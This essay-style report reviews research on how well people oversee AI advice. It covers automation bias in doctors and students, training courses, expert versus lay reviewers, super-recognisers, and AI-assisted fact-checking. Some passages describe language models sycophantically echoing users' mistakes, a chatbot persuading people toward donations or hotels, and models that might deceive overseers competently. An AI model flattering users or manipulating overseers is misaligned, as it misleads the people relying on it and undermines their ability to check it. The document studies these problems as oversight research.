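| Effect of the course | Wrong advice overridden | Right advice overridden | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 39% | 28% | 63.9% |
| More distrust | 49% | 38% | 58.9% |
| More trust | 29% | 18% | 68.9% |
| Better discrimination | 49% | 18% | 73.9% |

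After the course in distrust, people catch exactly as many errors as they do after the course in discrimination, but their accuracy falls by five points. The course in trust raises accuracy even though people catch fewer errors, so a researcher who reports only accuracy may mistake greater trust for greater skill. Even after the course in discrimination, these people score slightly below the 75% they would get by accepting everything.

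In the experiment's one clear improvement, participants who saw a fuller display of the AI's reasoning scored 66.9%, compared with 61.8% for those who saw only its verdict. Greater trust in the AI seems to explain most of this gain, since these participants overrode its advice less often both when it was right (23% against 32%) and when it was wrong (35% against 44%).

Psychologists have a standard measure for separating the two effects, which comes from research on how people detect faint signals:

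d′ = z(share of wrong advice overridden) − z(share of right advice overridden)

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. An overseer who can't tell right advice from wrong has a d′ of zero, however suspicious or trusting they are. The figures that Mishra and colleagues report give a d′ of about 0.31 with the plainest display and 0.38 with the fullest, so participants' ability to tell right advice from wrong barely changed while their accuracy rose by five points.

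The measure also shows how much a good course could help. Under the usual assumptions, a person with a d′ of 0.31 who checks an AI that is right 75% of the time should almost never override it. A person who chose well when to override it could reach about 78% accuracy with a d′ of 1, and about 87% with a d′ of 2.

### Twenty hours of AI literacy

A research team in Lahore ran trials with doctors who had taken 20 hours of training in AI literacy. The training covered what large language models (systems such as ChatGPT) can do, how to question them, and how to judge their output critically. It was much longer than most employers would pay for, and it addressed the AI's mistakes directly.

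In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 doctors worked through up to six written cases in 75 minutes. Graders scored their possible diagnoses, their evidence for and against each, and their proposed next steps. Doctors who could consult the model GPT-4o scored 71.4%, while those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. LUMS, the team's university, reports that *Nature Health* published the study.

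All the doctors had taken the course, so the large gap reflects the value of having the AI, not of the training. The AI alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it, which puts them below the deference baseline. But according to LUMS, the doctors outperformed the AI in 31% of cases, which involved warning signs and contextual details that the AI seemed to have missed. A doctor who could recognise such cases and deferred to the AI in the rest would have done better than both the AI alone and the doctors who used it.

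The gain in Pakistan was much larger than in a similar experiment with 50 US doctors, but the Lahore course may not be the reason. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) describe the US experiment in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the US doctors with access to a language model scored 76% and those without scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The Pakistani doctors scored only 43% without the AI, so they had far more room to improve.

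The Lahore team then tested what happens when the advice is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors with 20 hours of training each received six cases and could look at ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases, while the other half had access to unaltered recommendations. About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's summary for doctors, *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. *NEJM AI* published the trial, according to a talk abstract by Qazi (2026), *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?*

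The doctors who received flawed advice scored 73.3%, and the others scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If all of the difference came from the three cases with flawed advice, the doctors who received it scored about 28 points lower on those cases.

So 20 hours of training did not fully protect doctors from bad advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped at all. Doctors who hadn't taken the course might have lost the same 14 points, or many more.

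The 14-point difference also reflects the loss of correct advice, not only how many doctors the AI fooled. The comparison group had unaltered advice on all six cases, while a doctor who spotted every planted error still had to work out three diagnoses without that help. The earlier trial suggests how much this could lower scores. Its doctors without AI scored about 43%, some 42 points below the doctors with unaltered advice in this trial. A gap of that size on half the cases would lower the average by 21 points even if nobody believed a wrong recommendation. The comparison is rough because the trials had different participants and may have used different cases. But it means the team needs results from a group with no AI advice to support its explanation, automation bias.

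Planting errors in half the cases creates another problem, for anyone who wants to use this kind of test to judge a course. Suppose there are two possible answers, the AI is right a share p of the time, and a course makes people override everything more often by x percentage points. Their accuracy then changes by

−x(2p − 1)

If the AI is right half the time, this is zero, so extra suspicion doesn't lower accuracy. If the AI is right 95% of the time, ten points of extra suspicion lower accuracy by nine points. Medical cases have more than two possible answers, so the formula doesn't describe the Lahore trials exactly, but the danger is similar. A course that taught only distrust could do a lot of harm in a hospital with a good AI tool, even if the test showed no problem.

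A better trial would randomly assign doctors to the AI course or to an unrelated course of the same length. All the doctors would then get some cases with correct advice, fewer with wrong advice, and some with no advice. The cases without advice would show how well the doctors do alone, and the others would show how often they accept wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice.

A study of medical students runs into the same difficulty as the Lahore trials. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year students a lecture on what AI can and can't do. The students then ranked possible diagnoses for a patient, consulted a chatbot, and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students and got worse for 26. Both groups reported more influence from the AI than was reported by the 94 students whose accuracy didn't change. Hayden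 and colleagues conclude that students did not seem to reliably distinguish helpful from harmful influence.

That conclusion is stronger than the ratings support. Students who change an answer after talking to a chatbot will naturally rate the chatbot as influential, whether the new answer is better or worse. The study does show that, soon after a lecture on the AI's limits, more than a quarter of the students whose accuracy changed ended up with a worse ranking. It can't show whether the number would have been higher without the lecture.

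### When the AI repeats the overseer's own mistake

Unlike the radiologist reading scans, overseers who talk to an AI have to deal with sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users even when the users are wrong. If an overseer suggests a mistaken answer, the AI may repeat it as advice, and the overseer may take this as confirmation.

*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) tested whether training could prevent this. Sixty people with little experience of chatbots ranked items by their importance for survival in imaginary scenarios, first alone and then again after discussing their ranking with GPT-4o. They did this twice before the training and twice after. Everyone watched a video on AI literacy that mentioned sycophancy. One group then learned five general rules for writing clear prompts. The other learned to watch for the AI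 agreeing with them, and to use prompts that left out their own assumptions and asked for criticism and evidence.

People who began with worse rankings got worse advice, and the more of their errors the AI repeated, the worse their final rankings were. With the special training, the odds that the AI would put a user's wrong item in the same position as the user fell by about 74% relative to the change in the other group. But the AI was no less likely to include the wrong item somewhere in its list, and the users' final rankings were no more accurate. The 74% drop may also partly reflect a difference that existed before the training, because on a related measure the specially trained group started with more mirroring, which left more room for a decrease.

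Both groups had heard about sycophancy, so the experiment tested only the effect of the extra lesson. With about 30 people in each group, it could also have missed a modest improvement in accuracy. Still, the lesson changed what the AI wrote without making people better at judging it, which illustrates a general problem with teaching people to write better prompts.

### Does AI literacy make people harder to persuade?

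An AI might also talk its overseer into approving something. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tested a tutorial in which people play the part of a language model in training. They predict the next word, imitate example answers, and choose the responses that a reward system would rate higher. They also see how models pick up stereotypes and come to use emotional appeals. The control group watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI.

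The 274 participants then met an AI that was randomly assigned to ask them to donate to the charity Save the Children, try to get money from them for no stated cause, or steer them towards a featured hotel. People who had taken the tutorial had 42% lower odds of being persuaded. For example, if half of the control group were persuaded, about 37% of the trained group would be. The true reduction in odds could be much smaller, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 4% to 65%.

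The tutorial seems to have made people more distrustful overall, rather than better at telling honest requests from dishonest ones. They were less persuaded in all three situations, including the appeal for a real charity. Fan and colleagues, however, see signs that people responded differently to honest and dishonest requests. Among those who paid anything, the trained group gave more to the charity than the comparison group did (an average of $72, against $63) and less when the AI requested money for nothing ($43, against $61). But if the tutorial changed who was willing to pay, these averages compare different kinds of people, so they are weak evidence that the training made anyone more discerning.

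It's also hard to define a correct answer here. Refusing to donate isn't an error like missing a bleed, and a featured hotel may be a good choice. A test for overseers would need an AI that argued equally well for true and false conclusions, to show whether the tutorial made people reject only the false ones. Participants also encountered the persuasive AI soon after the tutorial, when they could easily guess what the study was about.

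Evaluating courses by asking people how much they trust AI can miss how the courses differ. Trust fell by about the same amount in both groups, from 4.9 to 4.5 on a seven-point scale after the history video and from 5.1 to 4.7 after the tutorial, yet the tutorial group was harder to persuade.

### Warnings and first-hand failures

Most of these lessons explain that AI makes mistakes and suggest how to respond. Researchers in aviation and industrial control studied similar lessons long before chatbots. A well-known review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which affects experts as well as beginners and teams as well as individuals. It also concludes that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, which means checking a machine too little because it usually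 works.

Parasuraman and Manzey explain both problems largely by attention. People become complacent when they have several things to do at once and the automated task competes with the manual ones for their attention. A person can know that a machine sometimes fails and still not check it, because something else needs doing. On this account, telling people again that the machine can fail won't help much, because a lack of knowledge didn't cause the problem.

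Later work supports the point about experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with the help of what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%.

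Some training can reduce automation bias, however, even if it cannot prevent it. Manzey's own laboratory found that people behave differently once they have seen a machine fail. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Students could check the aid by calling up readings such as tank levels and gas flows, but they also had two other small tasks to do.

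All the students were told that the aid might fail and that they should check it. During training, it worked perfectly for half of them. For the other half, it missed two of ten faults, and the experimenter made sure they found out. Everyone then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled the first nine faults correctly and missed the tenth.

Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to notice that fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed faults in training. The second group had also been checking more while everything seemed normal, calling up about 19 readings a minute compared with 14. When the aid missed another fault later in the session, the groups did about equally well, with 22% and 18% failing to notice. The warned group seems to have learned from a single real failure what it had not learned from the warning, but each group had only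 about a dozen people, so the percentages are very rough.

This is a better outcome than plain distrust because the students could check their suspicion against the readings. In the used-car experiment, people who doubted the advice had nothing to look up and could only rely on their own opinion of the price. Distrust does much less harm when people can easily check the advice. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who submitted a court brief citing six cases that a language model had invented. If those lawyers had been suspicious enough to look up every citation, they would have caught all six and had no reason to delete a genuine one.

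Teaching people to be suspicious can therefore be useful if the course also teaches them what to check. Bahner and colleagues don't report whether the extra checking led to problems such as false alarms or neglect of the other tasks. Neglect would matter for an overseer with 15 seconds per answer, because extra time spent checking one answer leaves less for the next.

### Do the gains reach new kinds of error?

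The spacecraft experiment also tested whether experience with one kind of failure prepares people for another. The last of the fourteen faults set off the alarm as it should, but the aid misdiagnosed it. About 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair. Those who had experienced missed faults in training did no better than those who had only heard the warning, and they had been no more careful about verifying the aid's diagnoses earlier in the session.

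An earlier experiment from the same laboratory had the opposite result. According to Bahner and colleagues, trainees who had seen the aid give false diagnoses later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch the system any more closely while the aid was silent. In both experiments, people learned to distrust only the function that had failed.

That is reasonable behaviour in some ways. A smoke alarm that misses fires may still be right whenever it sounds, and people who stopped trusting a device entirely after any failure would reject a lot of good advice. But it means the benefit of the training was specific, even within a single afternoon on the same machine and task. This fits the common-elements account from 1901 rather well, since a missed fault and a false diagnosis call for different habits. People catch a missed fault by looking at the readings when nothing seems wrong,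 and a false diagnosis by testing the explanation before acting on it.

A bleed that the scan tool doesn't highlight is the radiologist's equivalent of a missed fault. If she practises only on these, she may learn to search unmarked scans more carefully but still accept a highlighted artefact as blood. The hospital's practice set should include both kinds of error, along with cases where the tool finds the bleed but gives a misleading probability. The emergency doctors who did better on unfamiliar head scans after difficult questions don't contradict this, because the new scans still required the skill they had practised, finding and identifying bleeding.

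On the earlier faults, the students who later caught the false diagnosis had checked 89% of the readings they needed to verify the aid's diagnoses, compared with 49% for those who accepted it. So most of the failures began with incomplete checking. But about a fifth of the students who ordered the wrong repair had called up every reading that would have proved the aid wrong. They needed to understand better what the readings meant, and a reminder to be vigilant would not have taught them this.

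Both weaknesses could limit a course for people who review AI-written code. Reviewers who have seen a coding model leave out a security check without mentioning it may learn to search for missing code, but be no more sceptical when the model explains a crash. They would need to practise with both kinds of failure and know the software well enough to interpret what they found. They could probably ask "what would I see if this were wrong?" in both situations, but an instructor can't assume that they will think to ask it without practice in each.

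Spotting AI-made faces or text is a different skill from spotting an AI's errors. An overseer usually knows that an answer came from an AI and needs to find out whether it is right. Detecting the origin of content doesn't answer that question, because both AI-made and human-made content can be accurate or misleading. Detection courses do share a problem with training people to catch errors, because people who learn to call more faces fake will catch more fakes but also mislabel more real faces. Lessons that rely on visible flaws, such as distorted hands, may also stop working when new image generators no longer produce those flaws.

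Changing an AI's advice may be easier than training the person who receives it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a further trial from Lahore, found that 72 AI-trained doctors scored 7.6 points higher when they saw accuracy cues, including a rating for each recommendation. Unlike a general warning, such cues show a doctor which cases to doubt. The doctor still has to know enough medicine to find a better diagnosis.

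## Do overseers need general ability or knowledge of the subject?

A doctor who rejects an AI's diagnosis has to know enough medicine to find a better one. But experts are expensive, and people now ask AI systems about more subjects than any employer could hire experts in. Oversight would be far cheaper if an intelligent, careful person could check answers on an unfamiliar subject by questioning the AI closely and looking things up.

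### Questioning an AI about an unfamiliar subject

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people can do this. In its first study, 192 people from an online panel each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and Lojban, an invented language with very few speakers. They first answered alone, then questioned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, for about seven minutes per question and answered again. The researchers had told them that the model was usually right but not always. The model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when asked directly beforehand.

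On their own, people were right 55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. After questioning the model, they were right 71% of the time, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting its direct answer. The difference between 71% and 75% is unlikely to be due to chance. The half of participants who read the model's arguments for both options before questioning it scored 73%, and the others scored 69%.

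On the questions the model got wrong, 72 of the 192 people (38%) ended up with the right answer. The overall score implies that people also missed about 18% of the questions the model got right. To beat the model, they needed the first percentage to be more than three times the second, as in the used-car experiment, but it was only about twice as large.

Recchia and colleagues read the 72 successful conversations. Only one person reported having known the answer already. In 20 cases, the model supported the correct option during the conversation after first giving a wrong answer. In 40 others, people got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer from what it told them, or did both. So close questioning catches some errors without any knowledge of the subject. Recchia and colleagues doubt this will keep working, because a model that is wrong in a consistent way, or that deceives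 people competently, would leave few contradictions to find.

### Did the better reasoners do better?

After the main task, everyone took four tests of general ability. The numeracy test included problems such as working out the chance that a poisonous mushroom is red. In the logic test, people judged whether 24 conclusions followed from their premises, even when a premise was false. For example, if all animals have hair and birds have none, it follows that birds aren't animals. The reflection test used trick questions, such as what place a runner is in after overtaking the person in second. The last test was a difficult puzzle about moving blocks around a grid.

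Accuracy on the main task correlated with numeracy (0.25) and logic (0.15), but not detectably with the reflection test or the puzzle. Differences in numeracy account for about 6% of the variation in accuracy, and differences in logic for about 2%. Neither numeracy nor the reflection test significantly predicted any of the study's main outcomes once the analysis included other factors, such as the subject of the question.

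These correlations probably understate how much general ability matters, because each person answered only four questions and luck has a large effect on so short a test. Suppose success on one question correlates with success on another at 0.1, the low end of what researchers find between medical cases. The formula for combining cases then gives a correlation of only 0.31 between scores on two sets of four questions. With scores this unreliable, a true correlation of 0.45 between numeracy and skill at the task would appear in the data as about 0.25.

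But a correlation can't show that teaching people numeracy would help. Some participants may have taken the session more seriously than others, which would raise their scores on everything. The skill closest to what a logic course teaches also had one of the weaker correlations with accuracy.

### More time, more money and the whole web

The first study's participants were in a hurry and had no source except the model, so Recchia and colleagues ran a second study with 106 freelancers who had passed a small version of the task. Each answered 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, they read an answer and an explanation from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then searched the web for about 20 minutes without using AI. They earned at least $840, and the later participants could also earn $15 for each correct answer.

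The first group scored 74%. A second group, which also received the model's suggestions about what to look up, scored 73%. Even with hours of paid research, both groups did about as well as they would have by accepting every answer.

After searching the web, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, but a simpler reason may also be that the web pages a layperson finds are misleading on the same questions GPT-4 gets wrong.

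Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answers. They averaged 73%, but their scores varied far more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who saw the AI's answers, and two scored only 50% and 58%. The 106 people's scores clustered closely around 75%, as one would expect if most of them accepted most of what they read.

The group had only ten people, and the researchers did not assign them at random, but luck alone can't easily explain the spread in their scores. If all ten had been equally good, their scores on 48 questions would typically have differed from the average by about six percentage points. They differed by 12. Allowing for luck, the best two would probably score about 84% on a new set of questions, well above the AI. Nobody knows what made them better. They may have been cleverer, more patient or more practised at searching, but an employer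 could look for such people without knowing the reason.

In the second study, professional experience in law or medicine did not predict better results. This is only weak evidence that subject knowledge doesn't help. Few participants had such experience, and the analysis combined all 48 questions, only 12 of which were medical.

### Where the earlier success came from

Anthropic's 2022 experiment was much more encouraging. It used a design called sandwiching, in which people supervise an AI that is better than they are at a task but worse than experts. They try to get reliable answers from the AI without expert help, and experts then judge how well they did. This experiment used an answer key instead of experts for that last step.

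On exam questions from many subjects, people alone scored 57%. The AI also scored 57% when asked directly, and 66% with the best method of prompting. People who could talk to it scored 75%. On questions about a long story, with five minutes to answer, the scores were 49% for people alone, 67% for the AI at its best and 77% for the two together. Each human score comes from only four people. Anthropic recruited five for each task but left out one from each, because those two had scored 84% and 89% unaided and so didn't need the AI's help.

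Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that, on the exam questions, people sent more messages when they ended up wrong (5.6 on average) than when they ended up right (4.5). The difference was bigger in a repeat of the experiment. If questioning the AI had exposed its mistakes, longer conversations might have led to better answers. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the AI's answer to the rest. They conclude that knowledge the AI lacked "likely contributed" to the success. The pattern doesn't prove this, since hard questions would also make people talk longer and fail more often.

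Some arithmetic supports their explanation. Suppose people know the answers to a share k of the questions and guess among the four options on the rest. They would then score k + (1 − k)/4, and a score of 57% implies that k is about 0.43. If they answer those questions themselves and accept the AI's answer to the others, and the AI is right a share p of the time, they score

k + (1 − k)p

With p at 0.57 this comes to 76%, almost exactly what Anthropic's participants achieved. They could have done it without judging a single argument.

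The same sum gives 72% for the story questions, but people actually scored 77%. Recchia and colleagues found no link between conversation length and accuracy on that task. People could ask the AI for a quotation and then look for it in the story, so they could check its answers without previous knowledge.

A person's own knowledge adds less as the AI improves. With k still at 0.43, an overseer of an AI that is right 95% of the time would reach 97%, a gain of two points. This assumes that the AI is wrong as often on questions the person knows as on others. The real gain is probably smaller, because the few questions a very good AI gets wrong are likely to be ones that a layperson can't answer either. The argument for using experts is that they know enough to correct more of the AI's errors.

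### What experts catch

Rein and colleagues (2023) built a test called GPQA by asking specialists to write multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that people outside the field could not answer even with a search engine. Other specialists in the same field scored 65%. Highly educated people from other fields scored 34%, although they spent over half an hour per question on average and could use the whole web. Guessing would give 25%. The writers earned bonuses for questions that outsiders got wrong, so the gap is partly a product of the design. Still, the results show that for some questions, intelligence, scientific training and a search engine together are not enough.

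Experts don't always do better than laypeople. *AI Knows Best?* compared 47 trained tutors with 48 laypeople on a task from the tutors' own work, deciding whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. The AI's advice was right 80% of the time. The table gives the results when people saw the AI's verdict without an explanation.

| | Tutors | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
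| Accuracy with the AI's verdict | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| Went along with a wrong verdict | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Rejected a correct verdict | 20.6% | 13.4% |

The tutors resisted bad advice more often than the laypeople, but they also resisted good advice more often. They were no better at telling right advice from wrong. Calculated from these averages, d′, a measure of this ability, was 0.41 for the tutors and 0.42 for the laypeople. Because the AI was usually right, the tutors' scepticism made them less accurate.

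This may be because the tutors, as the first row of the table shows, were no better than laypeople at the task itself. They were 22 years old on average, and everyone in the experiment had just taken a short lesson on effective praise. So the study provides little evidence about people with deep knowledge, but it gives employers a reason to be careful about choosing overseers by job title. People who think of themselves as experts may overrule an AI more often without knowing more than anyone else.

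In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) studied people with expert knowledge of their subject. Ten scientists and engineers, recruited through NASA's Langley Research Center, asked questions about papers they had written themselves. They then judged the answers of Mixtral-8x7B, an older and fairly small model that could draw on the text of the papers.

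All ten experts noticed places where the model had misunderstood a paper. Some of these errors would have fooled almost anyone else. For example, when asked what a diffractive optic is, the model said it changes light through reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion. The answer sounds technical and is on topic, but the expert saw at once that it left out diffraction, the principle the device works by.

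Yet only one of the ten experts noticed that the model had made up details in its citations, and that expert noticed because the model had got their own name wrong. When Martin-Boyle and colleagues gave the experts a list of possible errors to look for, eight found invented citation details. Checking a citation doesn't require knowledge of physics. The experts seem to have concentrated on the science, where they had the most to contribute, and paid little attention to the references. Some might have found more errors on a second reading even without the list, and the study didn't test whether the list also made them reject good answers.

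At an earlier stage of the same project, two scientists and a developer of language models labelled the faults in 68 answers. They used 49 labels, of which 15 came only from the scientists and 14 only from the developer. In one answer about testing a set of microphones, the developer noted that important details were missing, while a scientist recognised which test was missing and that the tests were in the wrong order. The developer was more alert to problems in how the model extracted information from the text. An overseer with only one of these kinds of knowledge will miss errors that someone with the other kind would catch.

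### From generalists to specialists

AI companies pay many people to write and rate answers used to train their models. Much of this work once went to generalists, who could judge whether an answer was clear, polite and roughly right. As the models improved, companies increasingly wanted people who could judge answers in law, medicine or advanced mathematics. In September 2025, Business Insider reported that Elon Musk's company xAI had laid off about 500 people, roughly a third of the team that trained its chatbot Grok. The company said it was cutting back on generalist roles and would increase its number of specialists tenfold.

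A hiring decision is weak evidence about accuracy, because a company may also want to save money or need a different kind of data. But the errors that models make in professional documents are a good reason to prefer specialists for this work. *EXPERTLONGBENCH* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on long professional tasks such as summarising a legal case or writing a clinical note. Experts wrote or approved a checklist of what each document should contain. The models included content for more than two-thirds of the items, but much of it was wrong. The best model scored only 26.8% on a measure that combines completeness and correctness.

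That kind of failure is hard for a generalist to see. A good summary of a lawsuit names the cause of action, the law it rests on and the remedy the plaintiff wants. Anyone can check that all three are there, but only someone who understands the case can tell whether they are right, and Ruan and colleagues say that a skilled lawyer needs more than ten hours to summarise a complex case. The models they tested are now well out of date, but a summary that has all the required parts and the wrong content is still the kind that an overseer without subject knowledge would approve.

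The project also saved its experts' time. Writing the checklist for the legal summaries took more than ten hours, but an AI model could then apply it to every summary. A company that can't afford to have lawyers read every output may still be able to pay them for a few days' work.

### Choosing people instead of training them

Employers can also look for people who are already good at the task. The best evidence on this comes from a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Passport offices and police forces employ people to do this and usually train them with short courses.

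Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019), in *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, tested four of these courses. Sixty students took one of two one-hour online courses, and 204 staff of an Australian government agency took a half-day course. None of these three courses improved accuracy compared with unrelated training, but 93% of the agency's staff believed that the course had made them better. The fourth, a three-day course for British police staff, brought small gains on two tests with clear photographs. On pictures like those in real cases, its graduates scored 72%, and students without effective training scored 71%.

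These courses taught the exact job people had to do and included exercises with feedback, so specific training can evidently fail too. The courses spent much of their time on anatomy and on comparing features one by one, and an hour or half a day leaves little time for practice. The agency's staff had done the work for seven years on average, but that experience didn't make up for this. Towler and colleagues cite other studies in which people in such jobs didn't improve with time. Border officers, for example, usually never find out that they've let an impostor through.

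*Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) compared how well five groups of people could tell whether two photographs showed the same person, using difficult pairs. Super-recognisers are people with an unusual talent for recognising faces and no professional training. The score in the table is the chance that a person gives a higher "same person" rating to a random matching pair than to a random non-matching one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

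| Group | People | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic face examiners | 57 | 0.93 |
| Face reviewers, who make quicker checks | 30 | 0.87 |
| Super-recognisers | 13 | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 |

The differences between the three groups of face specialists could be due to chance, so untrained people with a talent for the task did about as well as professionals. Fingerprint examiners are the closest thing here to people with good general training, because they are used to comparing images carefully, but not images of faces. They did better than the students and worse than the face specialists. Their lead over the students may not reflect their training, because they had three months to finish the test and the students had one session.

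Scores varied widely within each group. Every group of specialists included someone who scored below the typical student, and every group except the students included someone who made no errors. An employer who relied on job titles would therefore have hired both some of the best judges and some of the worst.

One later study tested people on a form of AI oversight. Passport officers often receive a list of possible matches from face recognition software and have to decide which, if any, is right. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* reports that super-recognisers scored 76% on a simulation of this task, forensic examiners 69% and students 46%. There were only seven super-recognisers, too few to show whether they are better than examiners, but their lead over the students is very large. *Selecting police super-recognisers* also reports that super-recognisers did well on tests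 in which software had picked the non-matching faces for their similarity to the target, so they had to reject the kind of mistake that such software makes.

The super-recognisers qualified through face-recognition tests and the superforecasters through their forecasting records, rather than through tests of general intelligence. A hospital could similarly choose which radiologists oversee an AI tool by giving them a hundred old scans with the tool's output, some of it wrong, and picking the top scorers. It should then retest those radiologists on new scans, because some will have scored well by luck.

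### When the AI is as good as the expert

Phillips and colleagues also tested four face recognition algorithms. One from 2015 scored 0.68, the same as the typical student. The best one from 2017 scored 0.96, slightly above the typical forensic examiner.

Language models have since done the same on written tests. When GPQA appeared in 2023, GPT-4 scored 39% on it, far below the specialists. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that its o1 model had outscored experts with doctorates on a subset of the questions. Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test written by specialists, covers far more subjects than any one expert knows. The best model scored 8% when the test came out in early 2025, and top scores rose several-fold within the year.

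Experts find it harder to oversee an AI that is at least as good as they are. Recchia and colleagues cite Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), who reviewed 106 experiments and found that when people were better than the AI, the two together usually did better than either alone. When the AI was better, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone.

Experts can still help, because they and AI can make different mistakes. Phillips and colleagues averaged each examiner's ratings with those of the best algorithm. The typical pair made no errors on the test, although the typical examiner and the algorithm each made some alone. One examiner with the algorithm also did better than two examiners together. The examiners rated the photographs without knowing the algorithm's ratings, and the two were combined by averaging, so nobody had to decide when to overrule the algorithm.

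Combining an expert's judgment with an AI's is worthwhile only while the expert is not too far behind. Suppose a person and an AI both estimate some quantity, their errors are unrelated, and neither tends to guess too high or too low. A simple average of the two has a smaller expected squared error than the AI alone only if the person's expected squared error is less than three times the AI's. If the person's errors are typically twice as large as the AI's, their squared error is four times as large, and a simple average would have a squared error 25% higher than the AI's alone. Giving the person's estimate a weight of one-fifth would instead make it 20% lower. As the AI improves, the right weight for the expert keeps falling, and at some point the gain in accuracy no longer justifies the expert's salary. That point comes sooner if the two tend to make the same mistakes.

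Experts may remain useful for longer where they know things that the AI hasn't been told. The doctors in Lahore who outperformed GPT-4o did so on cases with warning signs and contextual details that it seemed to have missed. The NASA scientists knew which tests had mattered most because they had worked on the projects. A radiologist may know that a patient had surgery last month or that one of the hospital's scanners produces a particular artefact. Experts don't need to be cleverer than the AI to have this kind of knowledge, though a hospital could give the AI much of it through access to its records.

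Experts also supply the answers that researchers use to test non-experts. In sandwiching experiments, experts check afterwards whether the non-experts got correct answers from the AI. Once the AI is better than the experts at a task, researchers can no longer tell from a disagreement which of them is wrong. They can still run such experiments with older models or on tasks where experts are still better than the AI, but they then have to assume that a method that works there will also work on tasks where nobody can check the answers.

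## Do tools and AI assistance help overseers more than training does?

An organisation can also give its overseers tools or AI assistance instead of training them. Google DeepMind tested many kinds of AI assistance on one realistic task, and later had more practised people do the same task unaided. For *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked online workers to check single sentences from answers that Gemini, Google's chatbot, had given to real users. A sentence might be, for example, a claim that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae. The workers could search the web before deciding whether the sentence was accurate. Trained fact-checkers had already determined the right answer for all 1,918 sentences.

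Jain and colleagues also built an AI fact-checker. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, explains what they imply for each claim, and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict as its answer, and used the share of usable runs that agreed with that verdict as its confidence. The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual workers and 80.6% for a majority vote among the five or six workers who rated each sentence.

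A simple rule then divided the work. If the AI's confidence was above 62%, its verdict stood, and otherwise the workers' vote decided. People therefore decided 280 sentences, on which their vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Accuracy over the whole set rose from 87.7% to 89.3%, as the numbers imply:

(280 / 1,918) × (71.3 − 60.5) ≈ 1.6 percentage points

The workers were less accurate than the AI overall, but the combination beat the AI alone, and nobody had to work out when to overrule it. The rule works only if the AI is less confident when it is likely to be wrong. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off after seeing results on the same sentences, so the gain on new sentences would probably be a little smaller.

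### Which kind of help works?

Jain and colleagues then tried to make people better at fact-checking the 280 difficult sentences. They compared ten groups of about 72 workers each. One group had no help, and the others saw different parts of the AI fact-checker's output. One of these groups saw two full outputs that argued for opposite verdicts, which is a simple version of debate. The table shows five of the ten groups.

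| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change | 68.7% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |
| Two opposing outputs (debate) | No clear change | No clear change | 64.9% |

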